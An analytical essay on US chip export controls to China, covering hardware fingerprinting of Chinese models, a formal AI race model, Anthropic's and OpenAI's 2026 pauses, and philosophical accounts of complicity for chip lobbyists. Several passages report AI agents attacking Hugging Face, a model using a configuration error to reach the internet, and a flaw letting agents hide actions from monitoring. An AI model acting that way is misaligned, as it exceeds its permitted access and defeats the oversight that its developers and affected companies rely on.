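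Former OpenAI researcher Will DePue published *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* through Unemployment Labs on 12 November 2026. Before training, a developer fills a model's weights with random-looking numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. An Nvidia chip divides this work among its processor cores, so the same seed produces a different arrangement of numbers on a Hopper chip, which has 132 cores, than on a Blackwell chip, which has 148 or 152. Training leaves some of these numbers almost unchanged. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and layouts for ones that would reproduce the nearly unchanged numbers in published models.

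Six models released since April by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper. The strongest matches for the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations above the noise, compared with about 8 expected from chance alone in a search that large. The method also correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it.

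The match identifies the chip that produced the starting numbers, but a developer could in principle train the model on a different chip. It also doesn't show where the chips were. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* notes that Chinese companies could apparently rent Blackwell chips abroad legally at the time, just before the remote-access rule. Outsiders have checked only part of the work. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic verified it, but he doesn't name them. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

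If DePue is right, China's leading developers still depended on American technology for training four years after the controls began. Even the newest models he could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun matched Nvidia's Hopper chips. The one clear exception he found was Meituan's LongCat-2.0, whose weights showed no trace of Nvidia and which Meituan says it trained entirely on specialised AI chips. The other companies stayed on Nvidia's chips while Washington banned the best of them, so legal sales of the newest chips weren't needed to keep them there. Huang could answer that they relied on smuggled chips, rented chips and older legal ones. They probably did, but that means the controls haven't yet produced the independence he warns about, at least in training.

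### How far behind Chinese models are, and why

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models are rough. Anthropic and Brookings both put it at several months or more in the first half of 2026. Abiri, citing Stanford's AI Index for 2025, writes that the gap in measured performance fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, all after the controls began. A gap in test scores can't be converted directly into months, because scores bunch together when most good models get most of the questions right. American companies may also have better models than they have released.

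Chinese developers' lag doesn't by itself show whether the controls work, though supporters cite it as proof that they do and opponents cite how short it is as proof that they don't. Chinese developers were behind before October 2022. A shortage of capital also holds them back, while distillation, smuggling and rented chips help them catch up. Measuring the controls' effect would require knowing how long the lag would have been without them. If the lag is seven months, for example, it might have been two months without the controls, or six.

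The best-known precedent has the same difficulty. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to agree on which technology, including computers, to keep from the Soviet bloc. The Soviet Union still built its own computers. At the end of the 1960s it decided to copy IBM's System/360, and its versions reached users in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the successor. Soviet computing stayed behind for the rest of the Cold War, but central planning would probably have held it back even if the West had sold freely. Copying IBM also tied the Soviet Union to American designs without the United States having to sell it many machines.

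The Soviet Union got its own computers, but late, which is some encouragement for supporters of the chip controls. But it never had anything like China's commercial electronics industry, which sells worldwide and has rich private customers at home. A country that already manufactures in huge volumes has a better chance of catching up, so the controls probably won't delay China as long as they delayed the Soviet Union.

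Prices and the size of training runs are more direct signs that chips are scarce in China. By the end of October 2026, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, three times its price a year earlier. That rise reflects Beijing's limits more than Washington's, because the United States had licensed the chip. Servers with Blackwell chips, which Washington bans, cost more than 20 million yuan (about $3 million). If those servers also hold eight chips, each chip cost about $375,000, more than five times the roughly $70,000 per chip that Unemployment Labs calculates from a report about a data centre in Malaysia. That difference helps explain why Chinese companies prefer to rent abroad.

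The training runs were also small. DePue estimates that Kimi K3, Moonshot's flagship, would have needed 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months, and that the other runs needed fewer. The largest clusters have more than 100,000 chips. Moonshot may be efficient, or it may have been unable to get more chips. The estimate assumes that Moonshot trained the model on the same kind of chip that produced the numbers the estimate starts from.

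The new remote-access rule may help to settle whether controls work. Its threshold equals about 200 of the best Blackwell chips, so if Chinese developers did these runs on rented chips abroad, each of the data centres would now need a licence. The Indian Express reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". If Chinese releases slow over the next year while American ones don't, that will be much better evidence that controls work than the size of today's lag.

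### The next few years and the years after

For the next two or three years, the evidence favours Amodei. Huawei can't meet the demand it already has, so an H200 that enters China mostly adds to Chinese compute and rarely replaces an Ascend. If Beijing released the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong tomorrow, Huawei would still sell everything SMIC could make for it, though perhaps at a lower price.

Over a longer period, Huang may be right. SMIC has been trying to raise its output of advanced wafers fivefold in two years, to 100,000 a month, and to reach half a million by 2030. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese scientists had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which only ASML sells. In April of that year, ASML's chief executive had said this would take China "many, many years". A prototype is still far from factory production, however, and Huawei's Richard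 Yu says China's chipmakers still have to use the older kind of machine. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese companies to supply 86% of China's AI chip market by 2030, up from less than half in 2025, according to Reporter.gr's *Το σχέδιο της Huawei να γίνει η «Nvidia της Κίνας»*.

If those forecasts are right, threatening to withhold chips will have lost most of its force by the early 2030s. The controls may bring that date closer by sending money and engineers to Huawei, but nobody has a good estimate of how much closer. Suppose, as a made-up example, that unrestricted sales would delay Chinese self-sufficiency from 2030 to 2032. The threat would keep its force for two more years, but Chinese developers would have much more compute for several years. For a safety advocate who expects dangerous systems by 2028, as Amodei does, that is a terrible trade. The delay isn't worth much to someone who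 expects them in 2040 either, because it will have ended long before then. The argument for selling chips is strongest for someone who expects dangerous systems at around the time China becomes self-sufficient.

She would also need Beijing to let the chips in, which it has mostly refused to do. Selling more H200s is therefore a poor way to create dependence. The weaker cards that Chinese companies are ordering by the million might work better, if they compete with Huawei for inference and are much less useful for training a dangerous new model. If Beijing blocked those too, Huang's argument would barely apply in China.

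Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, told senators in June 2026 that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to America's lead. Because Huawei is short of factory capacity, keeping machines from SMIC limits the number of chips China can make, whereas keeping Nvidia's chips out raises what Chinese buyers will pay Huawei. Someone could therefore support selling China finished chips but not the machines, and Huang gives no argument against that in his statement. Over ten years, equipment controls probably matter more than chip controls to whether China can be held to any limit on compute.

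## Whether a larger American lead makes AI development safer

If the controls work as Dario Amodei hopes, Chinese developers will fall further behind over the next few years. That would make a catastrophe less likely only if American developers used their larger lead to be careful. A simple model of a race shows when they would have reason to do so, and the events of 2026 give some idea of whether they do.

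### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

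A team values its own successful AI at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's successful AI at 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it minds the rival winning. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins as long as the AI works, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams know how capable the others are, the leader's safety, s, will be its lead over the second team, L, divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues explain this result only briefly, but it follows from the second team's choice.

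- To overtake the leader, the second team has to choose a safety level just below s − L. Its AI then works with a probability of about s − L, so overtaking is worth s − L to it.
- If the second team lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the second team values that success at 1 − e. Conceding is therefore worth s(1 − e).
- The second team concedes if s(1 − e) is at least s − L, which simplifies to s ≤ L/e.

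The leader wants its AI to work, so it takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the second team to overtake it. Its safety is then its lead divided by the enmity, or L/e. For example, with a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8, its safety is 0.5. The second team could overtake it only with a safety of just under 0.1, which is worth just under 0.1 to that team. Conceding is worth 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the second team concedes. If the leader chose a safety of 0.6, overtaking would be worth about 0.2 and conceding only 0.12. The second team would then overtake with a safety of about 0.2, which would put everyone in more danger than the leader's original 0.5.

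Export controls could widen the American lead by holding Chinese developers back, and they could also increase enmity by convincing Beijing that Washington means to keep China down.

| Effect of the controls | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Lead up by a quarter | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.625 | 37.5% |
| Lead and enmity both up by a quarter | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 50% |
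| Lead up by an eighth, enmity up by a quarter | 0.45 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 55% |

So in this model the controls make AI safer only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity.

The effect of the controls also depends on how hostile the two sides were beforehand. If enmity is already 1, the highest value Armstrong and colleagues consider, the controls can't raise it, so any increase in the lead helps. Someone who thinks Beijing already sees an American victory in AI as a catastrophe should therefore favor the controls more than someone who thinks Beijing hardly cares. If enmity and the lead were both 0.4, the leader would already be taking every precaution. Controls that raised the lead to 0.5 and enmity to 0.6 would lower the leader's safety from 1 to about 0.83.

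The percentages in the table are meant only to show the direction of change. Nobody knows the real values or can convert a six-month lead into a number on this scale. The model also leaves out several factors that matter for the controls.

In one model of an AI race, teams gain nothing from finishing sooner once they are sure to win, so the leader uses its whole lead to take precautions. A real company has customers and investors, and might use the lead to build a better product instead. The leader in the model also knows exactly how dangerous its AI is. If a real company wrongly thinks its precautions are good enough, a longer lead won't make it add more.

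The race also ends when the first team finishes. Anthropic itself says that calling the competition with China a race can falsely suggest a finish line. A careless developer that reaches a dangerous capability a year after the leader can still cause a disaster. A longer lead would only postpone that, though others could use the time to prepare.

The result about the lead depends on teams knowing their relative capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues find that if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, safety depends on the number of teams, their enmity and how much capability matters compared with cutting corners, but not on the actual lead. With two teams, and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, raising enmity from 0.8 to 1 would lower safety from 0.625 to 0.5 whoever was ahead. Real developers have partial knowledge, because they can test each other's public models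 but not unreleased ones.

The teams are safest when they don't know how close their rivals are, because a team that knows a rival is right behind it has a reason to cut corners. So a supporter of the controls who wants developers to act on their lead has to hope that they know when it is large but don't find out when it is small.

### Rivals closer than China

In the model, the lead that matters is the one over the nearest rival, which for an American developer is usually another American developer. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a news site's repost and so a fairly weak source, Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Chip controls can lengthen the lead over Chinese models, but they don't affect the gap between American companies.

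For example, suppose an American company is 0.2 ahead of an American rival and 0.4 ahead of a Chinese one, and enmity among all three companies is 0.5. Competition with the American rival limits the leader's safety to 0.4, while competition with the Chinese company alone would allow 0.8. If controls pushed the Chinese company out of the race, the leader's safety would still be 0.4.

A supporter can reply that a Chinese company would mind an American victory more than another American company would. An American company that loses to another loses business, but its employees go on living under the same government. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity. If enmity can differ between teams, the same reasoning gives a separate safety limit for each rival, and the leader can be only as safe as the lowest limit allows. Suppose the American rival is 0.2 behind with an enmity of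 0.4, and the Chinese rival is 0.4 behind with an enmity of 1. The limits are then 0.5 and 0.4, so pushing the Chinese company further back would increase safety until the Chinese limit also reached 0.5.

By Amodei's figures, if "a few months" means three, the Chinese developers are two to four times as far behind the leader as the nearest American rival is. They would have to mind losing at least two to four times as much as that rival does to be the ones keeping safety low. That is possible, but people who defend the controls by pointing to the race with China rarely make this comparison.

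Removing a competitor might also help, because in this version of the model danger grows with the number of teams. But the effect is small when many teams remain. With capabilities spread between 0 and 0.5 and enmity at 1, disaster occurs about 92% of the time with five teams and 90% with four. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the best way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage them to merge, which Washington could do without chip controls.

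Anthropic gave some direct evidence about domestic rivals in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy for handling catastrophic risks. The old policy listed the safeguards required at each level of capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time.

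The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), makes the promise to delay depend on what competitors are doing. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. But that promise lasts only while it believes it has "a significant lead". Anthropic also promises to delay if all its close competitors have strong safety measures and its own are weaker, but not if a close competitor lacks such measures.

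Anthropic's reason resembles the case in the model where the leader chose 0.6 and the second team overtook it. Anthropic argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. An Anthropic employee who took significant responsibility for the change wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always warned it might drop key commitments if others didn't make similar ones.

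This supports Amodei's basic claim, since Anthropic, a company that worries about catastrophe, says in writing that its caution depends partly on its lead. But the policy refers to competitors in general, so having OpenAI or Google two months behind would release Anthropic from its promise just as having DeepSeek two months behind would. If American companies stay within a few months of each other, the promise would rarely apply, even if controls set China back by years.

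The other route to a delay, in which every close competitor has strong safeguards, doesn't need a lead. A law requiring those safeguards of all American developers would help. Chinese developers would still be a problem if they caught up without such safeguards, and the controls could probably help most here, by keeping careless developers out of the group whose behaviour Anthropic has to worry about.

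The policy sets a minimum, however. Anthropic (2026) made clear in April that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, even if the policy didn't require it. It has since slowed down more than once.

### What companies did with their leads in 2026

Anthropic's handling of its model Mythos Preview is the best evidence I know of that a lead can allow a developer to be cautious. The model could find software flaws and combine them into attacks without human help. In an October post on X, quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei said that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

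Some people used the delay to fix security bugs. Anthropic gave the model to selected partners in April, and reports that Firefox fixed more security bugs that month than in the whole of 2025. If an equally capable Chinese model had been public in February, attackers could have been searching for the same bugs while Firefox was fixing them. In this case, a lead over China plausibly made people safer, and export controls may have contributed to that lead.

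But Amodei describes sacrifices like this one as giving up part of Anthropic's "commercial lead", which suggests he meant its lead over companies that compete for the same customers. Most of those companies are American. The figures also come from Anthropic, which has an interest in looking careful.

OpenAI paused training in response to specific incidents. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, chief executive Sam Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again because a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access.

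In each case, the company was reacting to how its models had behaved. A developer whose agents have just broken into another company probably has to pause and investigate, whether the nearest Chinese developer is one month behind or twelve. A lead may have made pausing easier, since the September pause lasted less than a month and Chinese models were several times that far behind. But it's hard to believe that OpenAI would have carried on as normal without a lead.

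The September pause does show that a few weeks can be useful, which supports the claim that extra time helps, whatever its source. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the previously unknown flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. Outside evaluators also found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems that year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The evaluators had not verified the fixes when they reported in October.

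Anthropic's decision in November 2026 is a better test, because Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted it. The company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also paused the general release of new frontier models and decided not to use a new frontier model to help build more capable ones for the first 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay let Anthropic move staff to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 issues in its internal systems.

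Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race this close, according to Freedom Bunker. The delay used up almost half of Anthropic's three-month lead over other American companies, but between an eighth and a quarter of its 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese ones. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

Tech Trenches doubts that the delay set Anthropic back much. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check the new one, and Anthropic had released two new models ten days before it went public in November. But Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus that it was delaying the training run for more than a month, and that safety measures could slow its progress "relative to competitors". Since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, Tech Trenches accepts that there was some delay.

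Amodei also wants Congress to make all frontier developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model to build the next one, because he worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people understanding each step. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks Anthropic's own 14-day wait is absurdly short. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that recursive self-improvement takes six generations of models to produce extremely capable AI. Six 14-day waits would total only 12 weeks.

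The waits Amodei wants from Congress would be much longer. Six of them would add up to between 12 and 18 months, at least as long as his estimate of the entire American lead over Chinese models. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait. But if AI speeds up research as much as evaluators at METR found at Anthropic, where models were improving nearly twice as fast with its help, losing the newest model for three months would still slow researchers down considerably. A larger lead over China would matter most under a rule like this, because American companies would all wait together and falling behind each other would no longer be a reason to refuse.

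Without a rule, the companies are in what Axios calls a prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer that they all slow down, but each does better by continuing, whatever the others do. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed a petition for a slowdown, argued that survival depends on coordinating. Export controls could make a domestic agreement less risky by keeping outsiders from exploiting it, but they can't replace one.

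A lead can also speed rivals up, which can't happen in the model because the teams' capabilities are fixed from the start. Amodei says Anthropic can raise safety standards across the industry more easily if it is in the lead, but admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". thezvi argues that Anthropic draws others into the race by racing to superintelligence to set an example. The same argument could apply to a country. American releases show Chinese developers what is possible, and if the United States used its lead mainly to produce more impressive AI models, it would give China a reason to hurry.

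### A reason to slow down, or a reason not to

According to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei argues in his September essay that developers in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because China would pull ahead if they slowed by more.

But according to the same essay, coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". Unless China slowed down too, the controls would have to slow Chinese developers about as much as caution slowed American ones to preserve that lead. That would be hard because Chinese developers can get around the controls by smuggling or renting chips.

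President Trump drew the opposite conclusion, seeing the American lead as an achievement that slowing down would put at risk. *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he rejected calls for safety rules three times in three days when Amodei published the essay. According to Business Today's *Don't kill the Golden Goose*, he wrote that the United States was leading every other country "by a lot", and that this was the only reason for the outcry against AI. He didn't say that the race was too close for caution.

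Trump's reaction is a problem for Amodei's 2025 argument to ChinaTalk that a close race would make Congress reject safety laws. That prediction may well be right, but Congress wouldn't necessarily accept such laws if the US had a comfortable lead. A wider lead would take away the argument from opponents of regulation that the lead is too small to risk, but it would strengthen their argument that the current approach is working.

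Amodei's supporters can reasonably answer that Trump would probably have opposed safety rules whatever the size of the American lead. They need only show that the lead gives legislators who worry about both AI and China one less reason to vote against them. Some legislators must fit that description, but we can't yet tell how many. The best evidence would be a law that Congress rejected when Chinese models were close and passed once they had fallen behind, and nothing like that has happened. For now, the lead seems to make caution easier for people who already want it and to have very little effect on people who don't.

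If that is right, the safety value of the controls depends heavily on who runs American AI companies and the American government. An extra year's lead over China would do much more for safety with Amodei's proposed law in force than under a president who says that "whoever wins AI, wins". An opponent of the controls could fairly point out that the US imposed them without such a law, though a supporter could reasonably answer that chips sold in the meantime can't be recalled once the law passes.

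Rendall and colleagues avoid this dependence by recommending that the United States improve AI safety both unilaterally and with other countries. Unilateral caution can backfire in the model, because a leader who is too careful gets overtaken. But some precautions don't slow a developer down much. Protecting model weights from theft, for instance, might even preserve a lead, and a company can do that without waiting for the controls to give it a larger one.

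### What the lead is a lead in

So far the lead has meant a lead in the most capable models. Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education and approaches the question from competitive debating, thinks Amodei hasn't explained why such a lead would matter as much as he says. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop developing AI while China continues, but he wants to know what the lead is in, how large it is, how long it will last, and how it would turn into power over another country.

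The United States could lead in frontier models while China leads in robotics, manufacturing or the use of AI in hospitals and government offices. Bauschard thinks the differences that matter are those that change what one side can do to the other. He gives the example of China being able to carry out cyberattacks on American weapons that the United States could neither detect nor recover from. Judging whether an advantage is of this kind requires knowing whether it works reliably outside tests, whether the other side has countermeasures, whether its owner can deploy it at scale, and whether it will still exist after the next release.

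Amodei's main example is AI-driven drones, which he thinks could let China dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard answers that a better model isn't enough, because a country also needs minerals, factories, trained engineers and a way to get the drones to the fighting. Chip controls have little direct effect on most of these. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who doubts that even superintelligence could easily overcome a nuclear power's countermeasures and neutralise its deterrent. They also cite others who think espionage would soon wipe out any advantage.

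Amodei could reply that AI improves the other things too. Anthropic expects advanced models to speed up research in chips, biotechnology and materials, so that a lead in models would become a lead in everything else. It also says that a new capability for finding software flaws or for targeting could be in use within weeks. The Mythos case makes the claim about software flaws quite believable, because a model can exploit them without a factory. The claim about drones is much less certain.

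How easily a lead turns into power also affects how safe the race is. If a few months' lead in AI models gives a country little power over others, neither side has much reason to fear the other's success. Enmity would be low, and in the model even a small lead would allow plenty of precautions. The United States could slow down without giving up anything vital, and the safety case for chip controls would be weak because nobody would need much of a lead.

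If being ahead in AI is decisive, China has strong reason to fear an American win. Bauschard warns that China might see an overwhelming American lead as "a closing window" and act against Taiwan or American AI projects while it still can. When enmity is this high, a longer lead is worth more but is also more likely to provoke the danger it is meant to prevent.

Bauschard sees a further problem with the decisive case. Amodei warns that increasingly autonomous AI could escape human control, but when he discusses China, Bauschard says, he assumes that the same systems will obey whichever government owns them. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control AI powerful enough to make factories, minerals and alliances irrelevant. Amodei answers that careful developers could keep control if they had enough time, and that Chinese developers would run risks that American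 companies are preventing. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 belonged to an American company that was well ahead of its Chinese rivals.

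## When resisting a policy counts as complicity in a risk

Even if selling advanced chips to China makes a catastrophe more likely, everyone who lobbied for the sales wouldn't necessarily share the blame, since people can raise a risk through an honest mistake. Critics who accuse a chip supplier of something worse than a mistake usually mean complicity, which is blameworthy involvement in a wrong that someone else commits. Philosophers disagree about what counts as such involvement, which matters here because a lobbyist is several steps away from any harm.

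### What makes someone an accomplice

The legal philosopher John Gardner argued in *Complicity and Causality* (2007) that an accomplice, like the principal who commits the wrong, has to make a causal difference to it, but does so through the principal. If a man pays a hitman to shoot his enemy, only the hitman is the killer, but the man's payment caused the killing. Someone who tries to help a criminal and has no effect on him may have done wrong, but Gardner doesn't call him an accomplice, just as a failed attempt at murder isn't murder.

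Kutz (2007), a reply to Gardner by the philosopher Christopher Kutz, raises the difficulty that the wrong would often have happened without the accomplice. A burglar who breaks in with a borrowed crowbar might have used a brick instead. Gardner answers with the example of an arms dealer who says that if he didn't sell the weapons, somebody else would. Even if there would be just as many arms deals without him, the dealer must still answer for his own deals, which replaced a competitor's. Gardner thinks that preventing the competitor's deals could justify the dealer's own only if he sold for that reason, and he plainly didn't.

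A similar test applies to chips. Jensen Huang says that bans on American chips help Huawei, and he may be right about the market. But on Gardner's reasoning, a supplier can use this as a moral defence only if it sells partly to prevent the harm it expects from Huawei's growth. That rules out a supplier that would sell just as eagerly if Huawei didn't exist.

According to *On Complicity and Compromise* (Lepora and Goodin 2013), Kutz holds that people are complicit because they intend to do their part in something a group does together, whether or not their part makes a difference. This suits cases like the firebombing of Dresden, where hundreds of planes took part and grounding one might have changed almost nothing.

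On Kutz's account, a lobbyist for chip sales isn't really an accomplice of a reckless Chinese laboratory, because he isn't part of its project and may never have heard of it. But he is working with his colleagues and a trade association to get the chips sold. If that joint effort is wrong, he is complicit in it even if his own work made no difference.

Chiara Lepora, who has worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin require less for complicity than Kutz does. They think a person can be complicit in a wrong without joining in it, just as someone who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop. She is complicit if she contributes voluntarily and knows or should know both that she is contributing and that what the other person is doing is wrong, even if she doesn't want it to happen.

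That is a low bar, and meeting it only means that she must justify her conduct. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, aid organisations worked in refugee camps dominated by the forces that had carried it out. They knew the militias diverted aid and sheltered behind the refugees. Lepora and Goodin count the organisations as complicit in that abuse, but think some of the help was right, such as medical care at the height of a cholera epidemic.

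Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024), in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, apply the book to doctors whose fertility clinics push unproven treatments. In their view, complicity always carries some blame, but whether a doctor is blameworthy overall depends on how she responds. She might challenge the practice, reduce her own part in it, or at least openly justify it while raising her concerns. A complicit chip supplier could similarly press for safety conditions on the sales it wants.

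### Whose wrong it would be

Complicity requires that someone else did wrong, and the catastrophe that many safety advocates fear most might happen without any wrongdoing. Engineers could take every precaution anyone had thought of and still lose control of a model. If nobody did wrong, the company that sold them chips can't be complicit.

A better candidate is the risk that a careless developer imposes on everyone else. A laboratory that trains a dangerous model without testing it wrongs other people even if no harm results, much as a drunk driver does. A supplier that knowingly helps it can therefore be complicit even if no catastrophe ever happens. But it is hard to show that a particular customer is reckless. Anthropic's finding that few leading Chinese developers had published safety test results is some evidence of recklessness, though a company can run tests without publishing them.

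The same reasoning applies to American customers. If OpenAI's precautions were reckless when its agents attacked Hugging Face, then whoever knowingly supplied the chips may have been complicit too. Export controls don't restrict sales to American companies, and someone who cares about complicity in reckless development can't object only to sales in China.

A government that misuses AI, for example to design a biological weapon, is a much clearer wrongdoer. The chip supplier would be complicit if it knew, or should have known, where its chips were going and what they would be used for. But a supplier that ignored signs that its chips were being diverted to a weapons laboratory would meet Lepora and Goodin's conditions far more easily than one that had only argued for a looser rule.

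The supplier might also do wrong directly. A shopkeeper who sells fireworks to a seven-year-old isn't the child's accomplice, because the child does nothing wrong, but he takes an unreasonable risk with the safety of the child and the neighbours. Likewise, a chip supplier could be to blame for an accident in which no one else did wrong, if it knew or should have known that its sales made such an accident much more likely. This is probably the best way to state the charge when the risk is loss of control over AI, although strictly speaking it isn't a charge of complicity.

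Officials do wrong if they drop a protection they know the public needs, and anyone who knowingly helped persuade them contributed to that wrong, including lobbyists who don't sell anything. This charge requires showing that the control protected the public, but it doesn't require finding a reckless laboratory in China.

### Scoring an accomplice's blame

In English law, an Act of 1861 makes anyone who aids or abets a serious offence liable to punishment as a principal offender. Kaiserman (2021) argues in *Against Accomplice Liability* that the law should abandon this form of liability. Lepora and Goodin keep the idea of complicity but treat the blame as a matter of degree.

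Lepora and Goodin make it a function of four things: the badness of the principal's wrong, the accomplice's responsibility for her own act, the size of her contribution, and the extent to which she shares the wrongdoer's purposes. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of the book, gives the formula as:

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

Here CB is the accomplice's blameworthiness, and the other letters stand for the four factors:

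- BF, the badness factor, measures how bad the wrong is, not how bad the wrongdoer is. In one of the book's examples, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman. Jim does something worse than Sam does, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acted under duress.
- RF, the responsibility factor, depends on whether the accomplice acted voluntarily, knew that she was contributing, and knew that the principal's act was wrong. Ignorance counts as knowledge if she could and should have found out. If any of the three is missing entirely, her responsibility is zero.
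- CF, the contribution factor, depends largely on centrality. To find it, list the ways in which the wrong could happen, weighted by probability, and work out in what share of them her act is necessary. Contributions also count for more if they are closer to the wrong in the causal chain or harder to reverse, or if she helped plan the wrong.
- SP, shared purpose, depends on how far her aims overlap with the wrongdoer's, how strongly she holds them and how much they guide what she does.

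Suppose an executive at a chip company persuades officials to let it sell to a Chinese laboratory, which then trains a dangerous model without testing it. Let the badness of that wrong be 100. The executive acted freely, which scores 1. She had a good idea that the sale would help the laboratory, which scores 0.8, and some reason to suspect that it skipped tests, which scores 0.5. Multiplying the three scores gives her a responsibility of 0.4. Multiplication is a simple way to make responsibility zero when any score is zero.

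Suppose that, if the laboratory trains the model, there is a 10% chance that it got the chips only because of her lobbying, a 50% chance that officials would have approved the sale anyway, and a 40% chance that it would otherwise have used smuggled, rented or Chinese chips. Her lobbying is necessary only in the first case, so her centrality is 0.1. She would much rather the laboratory ran its tests, so her shared purpose is 0. Leaving aside the other parts of contribution, her blame is 0.4 × 100 × 0.1 = 4.

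| Change to the example | RF | BF | CF | SP | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 100 | 0.1 | 0 | 4 |
| She has a report proving that the laboratory skips its tests | 0.8 | 100 | 0.1 | 0 | 8 |
| Officials would have refused without her | 0.4 | 100 | 0.6 | 0 | 24 |
| She wants the laboratory to skip its tests and win | 0.4 | 100 | 0.1 | 20 | 12 |
| The laboratory takes every reasonable precaution | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

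The numbers are only good for comparing similar cases. Oddly, because the formula adds shared purpose separately, the executive who wants the laboratory to skip its tests gets the same 8 points whether her lobbying was decisive or hardly mattered. The review *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin* calls the book's framework "a bit clunky", though helpful. It helps here because it separates questions that people mix up when they argue about Nvidia, such as whether its lobbying changed anything and what the company knew.

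### From a lobbyist's office to a catastrophe

The example assumes that the laboratory trains its dangerous model, which a lobbyist can't know in advance. For the lobbying to lead to a disaster, it has to change the rule, the change has to give China chips it would otherwise lack, a developer has to use them to train a dangerous model it couldn't otherwise have trained, and that model has to cause the harm.

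Any of these steps can fail. Lobbying was only one influence on the H200 decision, and Beijing then kept most of the chips out. Lepora and Goodin hold that a person bears less responsibility for a wrong when many "chance and choice nodes" lie between their act and the wrong, because the wrong is less certain to follow.

A risk that depends on a long chain of events isn't necessarily negligible, though. Suppose, for illustration, that a campaign has a 5% chance of changing the rule, that the change has a 30% chance of bringing in many more chips, that those chips have a 10% chance of enabling a dangerous model, and that the model has a 1% chance of killing a billion people. The combined chance is only 1.5 in 100,000, but the expected toll is 15,000 deaths. A lobbyist who believed those figures would need a very good reason to go ahead.

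But if a calculation like this were enough to establish complicity, it would implicate too many people. With a billion lives at stake, even a newspaper column or a vote could carry an expected death toll. So could supporting the controls, if they made war over Taiwan slightly more likely. Multiplying probabilities can show that an effect is worth worrying about, but whether someone is to blame for it also depends on what they knew and why they acted.

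### Officials who could have said no

Lobbyists can say that they only asked. Officials were free to refuse, so the decision and its consequences belong to them.

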